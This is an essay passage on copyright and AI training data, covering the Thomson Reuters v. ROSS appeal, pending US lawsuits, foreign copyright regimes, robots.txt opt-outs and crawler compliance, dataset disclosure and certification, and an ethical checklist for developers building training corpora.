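The first American appeal court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, a start-up called ROSS Intelligence. ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments, which nobody owns. It wanted to compete with Westlaw, a research service whose owner, Thomson Reuters, employs editors to write headnotes, short statements of each point of law in a judgment. ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content for training, but Thomson Reuters refused (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025).

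ROSS then hired LegalEase to prepare training material, as Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the opinion of the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Its writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS converted the memos into machine-readable form, and its program learned from them which passages answer which questions.

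An expert for ROSS had identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. The trial judge compared each headnote with the underlying judgment and found that, for 2,243 of them, no reasonable juror could doubt that somebody had copied the headnote. On 29 September 2026 the appeal court upheld his ruling that the copying was not fair use. It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although ROSS had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose in order to become a direct competitor. ROSS had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

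| Factor | *Bartz*, training copies | *Bartz*, pirated library | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, trial court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Authors | Developer | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | ROSS |
| Amount copied | Developer | Authors | Developer | ROSS |
| Market effect | Developer | Authors | Developer, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair | Not fair | Fair | Not fair |

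In each column the side that won on purpose and market effect won the case.

The decision applies only partly to generative models. The court noted that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI", since it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. A chatbot that drafts recipes and fixes spreadsheets doesn't have a purpose highly similar to a novel's. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom*, the copyright lawyer Aaron Moss made a similar point about the trial ruling, saying that models such as ChatGPT have many uses. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, whereas most of the large lawsuits are in New York and California.

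But *Ross* weakens developers' common defence that training is harmless because nobody reads the copies. ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. The trial judge counted this in ROSS's favour on one fair-use factor, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports, but ROSS still lost. So copying that no audience sees can still be unfair if it helps a developer build a substitute. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court cared what the model was for.

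The ruling also passes the human-learning test. People at LegalEase did the copying when they wrote other people's sentences into their memos. If ROSS had put those memos in a training manual for human researchers, the copying would have been the same. The decision also doesn't stop a law graduate from reading headnotes for ten years and then founding a rival to Westlaw. But the ruling is a poor guide to what creators are owed, because the editors wrote the headnotes for Thomson Reuters, which holds the copyright and will collect whatever ROSS has to pay.

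*Ross* resembles Case D most closely of the four cases. A developer that fine-tunes a model on ten of one novelist's books to sell similar ones has the same purpose as the novelist and wants her customers. It also depends on one source, as ROSS largely did. A court could still distinguish the two, because the fine-tuned model writes new text and American copyright doesn't protect style. But an appeal court's reasoning now supports a novelist when a rival model is aimed at her readers, though not when her work is just part of a general corpus.

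Lawyers on both sides have offered readings of the decision before other courts interpret it. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view. Authors Alliance accuses the court of doing "a disservice to fair use" in the full title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). ROSS, which closed its platform in 2021, intends to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

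### Cases still waiting for a decision

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft together, including those brought by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

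Creators take both sides in those briefs. The film-maker Ken Burns, the Writers Guilds and the writers' group PEN America support the plaintiffs. The writer Kevin Kelly, the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. and Authors Alliance support the developers, as does the American Library Association. The United States government has told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In a brief joined by Cate Blanchett, the talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation argue that training licences are workable, while Sag argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both could be right, since an agency can negotiate for a film star but nobody can negotiate for the owners of a hundred million blog posts.

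The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified for the usual minimum award of $750, the total would be $8.1 billion, which gives both sides a reason to settle whatever the judge thinks about fair use.

In California, music publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a daylong hearing, the judge seemed open to part of this defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use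 (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

Her frustration is understandable, because the moral answer also depends on whether Claude recites a songwriter's lyrics, as ChatGPT did in the Munich case, or writes new ones.

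### Europe, Britain, Japan and India

**The European Union** lets rights holders opt out. A 2019 directive allows anyone to copy works for automated analysis, including commercial analysis, if they have lawful access and the rights holder hasn't reserved the right. The lawful-access condition rules out Case B. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. For other works, under the directive's preamble, a contract or a plain declaration is enough, so the "no AI training" statement in a printed novel, which probably adds nothing in American law, may count in Europe. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court found that a picture agency's ban on automated downloads, written in ordinary English in its terms of use, was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021.

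The directive protects only creators who know about it, so the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to adopt a policy for finding and obeying opt-outs, and publish a summary of what the model was trained on. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that don't comply. The Act's preamble says the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place. A preamble isn't binding, but without something like this a developer could avoid the opt-out by training in a country that has none and then selling the model in the EU.

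**The United Kingdom** allows copying for computational analysis only in non-commercial research, so in principle a company that trains there needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed a European-style opt-out with more transparency. In the consultation's online survey, 3% of respondents chose that plan and 88% wanted licences in every case. Most people who respond to copyright consultations have rights to protect, so the results don't measure public opinion, but they made the plan hard to pass. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred the plan. The existing law still stands, but it does little against developers that train abroad, as Getty found in its case against Stability AI.

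**Japan** comes closest to allowing free use. Since 2019 its copyright law has permitted any use of a work whose purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Reading a novel for pleasure is enjoyment in this sense, but calculating which words follow which is not. The rule treats training much as Drassinower treats plagiarism detection, as copying that doesn't use the work as a work.

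Under official guidance from 2024, a developer loses the Japanese exception if it also aims to make the model output the creative expression of particular works, for example by deliberately fine-tuning on a small set until the model reproduces them. Imitating a style is still allowed. So Case D would depend on whether the developer was trying to reproduce the novelist's expression or only her style. That distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because the same fine-tuning run can teach a model both an author's style and her sentences.

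Singapore goes further than Japan in one respect. Its 2021 copyright law allows commercial analysis of works that the user has lawful access to, and cancels any contract term that forbids it. A site there cannot prohibit AI training by contract, though it can still block a crawler. This protects researchers against platforms that want to sell access to their users' posts. It also stops the novelist from setting conditions for entering her own website, the one power she has under McIntyre's gallery argument.

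India has the most direct proposal for compulsory payment. In December 2025 a committee set up by its commerce ministry recommended a licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, and creators couldn't refuse. In exchange, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would also make developers pay. In October 2025 Australia's government ruled out an exception that would have let developers train on creative work for free.

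The Indian plan fits creators' collective claim best, but it does nothing for the pacifist who would refuse at any price. It also handles Case D badly, because if one licence covers all training, a developer could pay the standard rate and then build a substitute for a single living novelist without asking her. An exception for models aimed at particular creators would fix this, much as the radio station's fee doesn't cover the advertiser's use.

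### Asking crawlers to stay away

An opt-out works only if a refusal reaches the developer. The usual way to refuse is a text file called robots.txt at the root of a website. To keep out GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, the novelist would write:

`User-agent: GPTBot`
`Disallow: /`

The first line names the crawler, and the second marks the whole site as off limits to it. A well-behaved crawler fetches this file before anything else and follows it, but compliance is voluntary.

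Website rules can't cover reposted copies or paperbacks, and they leave other gaps even when crawlers follow them. The novelist has to know the name of every crawler she wants to block, including new ones. The file was also designed to control visits, not how pages are used, so if one crawler collects pages for both a search engine and an AI product, she has to accept or refuse both.

Several groups are trying to fix this by having the signal specify which uses it covers. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, is drafting a common vocabulary for saying whether a work may be used to train AI. Cloudflare introduced its own version in 2025, with separate settings for search, for AI systems that look up a page to answer a question, and for training. Another scheme, Really Simple Licensing, lets a site state a price. These would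 let the novelist allow some uses and refuse others, which most opt-outs don't, but they are still requests.

The evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. For about six weeks, researchers at Duke University tracked crawlers on the university's websites while changing the robots.txt rules. Crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including those that gather pages for AI search, seldom checked the file. TollBit, a company that charges AI firms for access to websites, found that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. The trend is discouraging for the novelist, though TollBit profits if publishers worry about scraping, and many of the requests may have come from tools fetching a page for one user, which some companies don't consider crawling.

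Her work may still be copied even if most crawlers obey her. If 20 crawlers visit her site and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying her, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A single disobedient crawler can be enough to spread her work, because its copy may end up in a public dataset that everyone else downloads in good faith.

Refusals prompted by distrust of AI developers also affect people who build corpora for other purposes, because robots.txt usually doesn't distinguish a company from a university or an archive. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, studied the websites behind C4, a widely used public corpus. Between 2023 and 2024, those sites used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in C4, and over a quarter of the text from its most important sources.

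### Publishing sources and certifying models

Every rule other than free use depends on some disclosure, because a novelist who doesn't know that a developer has her books can't object or claim payment. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) describes a first wave of AI regulation that focused on what goes into models, and gives California's Training Data Transparency Act as an example. The Act requires developers to publish a general description of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted works and whether they were bought or licensed.

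General descriptions such as "publicly available books and websites" are less useful than they seem, because they are true of nearly every corpus. The European template requires a large developer to name the biggest public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. A newspaper will appear on that list, but the novelist's small website won't, and the template doesn't require the titles of individual books.

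Developers object that a full list would reveal trade secrets and invite lawsuits. The first concern is real, because choosing and mixing sources takes skill, but a searchable index could let people look up particular works without revealing the whole mix. The books settlement with Anthropic already provided a list of titles that authors could search. The risk of lawsuits hardly justifies secrecy, because developers should publicly defend the legality of what they did.

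Certification instead rewards developers that can prove they had permission. Newton-Rex, the composer who criticised opt-outs, founded the non-profit Fairly Trained, which began certifying models in January 2024. It accepts training data that the developer licensed, owns, took from the public domain or used under an open licence, but it doesn't accept fair use as a substitute for permission. Most of the first certified companies made music generators, a field with a few large catalogues whose owners are clear.

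A certificate mostly shows that the rights holders agreed. A certified model can be trained on the session drummer's playing even if nobody asked her. Licensed collections can also contain the output of models trained on unlicensed work. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as commercially safe and trained mainly on its own stock library, but in 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images came from AI systems, including the rival generator Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded those images to the library, and Adobe had paid for them. A buyer who cares about creators should ask where the works came from as well as whether they were licensed.

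### A checklist for building a corpus

The law leaves developers a good deal of freedom, particularly in the United States and Japan. A developer who wants to avoid wronging creators, not just losing lawsuits, could take these steps before training.

1. **Obtain every copy lawfully and keep the proof (Case B).** A pirated file contains the product of a creator's work, and the sales it replaces pay for new books. This usually goes wrong at second hand, when a developer downloads a convenient dataset without asking who compiled it, or hires a contractor and doesn't look at its methods. On appeal ROSS didn't even dispute that LegalEase's copying counted as its own, as Montgomery-Reeves notes.

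2. **Record where each work came from, when, and on what terms (all four cases).** Someone has to be able to answer for a borrowing, which is the part of Bozenhard's idea of responsibility that applies to companies. Records also make the later steps possible. Engineers often destroy them by accident, because the program that strips headers and page numbers from a text strips the author's name and the copyright notice too.

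3. **Obey refusals, and check them again before each training run (Cases A and C).** A website owner may set conditions for machines, and a developer that ignores a printed refusal can't claim that the author wouldn't have minded. The common failure is to check once. A developer may collect a story in March and train on it in November, after its author has closed her site. Another is to obey the site and then take the same story from a reposted copy.

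4. **Leave out work that its author shared with a limited circle (a variant of Case C).** Under the personality argument, a draft posted to a critique group is speech to that group. Crawlers can't recognise such places reliably, because a private forum with a careless setting looks the same to a program as a public one. A person should therefore look through the sources that contain mostly unpublished writing.

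5. **Remove duplicates, then try to get the works back out (Cases A, C and D).** If the weights hold her chapters, the developer is distributing her text. Software that removes exact copies misses a chapter with a different page header or a few typing errors, and a test that prompts only with opening lines misses a memorised ending.

6. **Check who really holds the right to license, and where the money goes (Case A, and any purchased catalogue).** The labour and fairness arguments favour the people who made the works. A publisher may sell a right that a 1998 contract never gave it. The developer can ask for a warranty, but a warranty only settles who pays if the publisher was wrong. It is better to ask whether the authors know about the deal and what share they receive.

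7. **Contribute to a common fund (Cases A and C).** A company that draws on a shared culture at this scale owes something towards its upkeep, even if it bought its copies. Where no fund exists, it can support one or pay for grants and libraries. The money easily ends up with whoever has the largest catalogue, so the terms should reserve a part for living creators, whether or not they still own their rights.

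8. **Ask first before training on one living creator's work (Case D).** The burden is one conversation, and the harm to her future books could be serious. A developer can evade this step without noticing. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 30 authors' books did it through a service that OpenAI sells to anyone, so a company may host hundreds of such models that its own staff never chose to build. It should ask customers whose work they are uploading. Adding two similar authors to the set doesn't remove the duty either, if the model's purpose is still to write like her.

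9. **Keep creators' names out of the product unless they agree (Case D).** Her name is hers in a way that her style isn't, and using it to sell imitations trades on readers' trust in her. Marketing departments generally know this. The name tends to survive in less visible places, such as a menu of styles, a suggested prompt or the keywords that bring customers to the page.

10. **Publish the sources in a form that one person can search (all four cases).** An opt-out without disclosure isn't a real chance to refuse. A long document listing datasets by their technical names satisfies a regulator but doesn't help a novelist, who wants to type in her own name and see what comes up.
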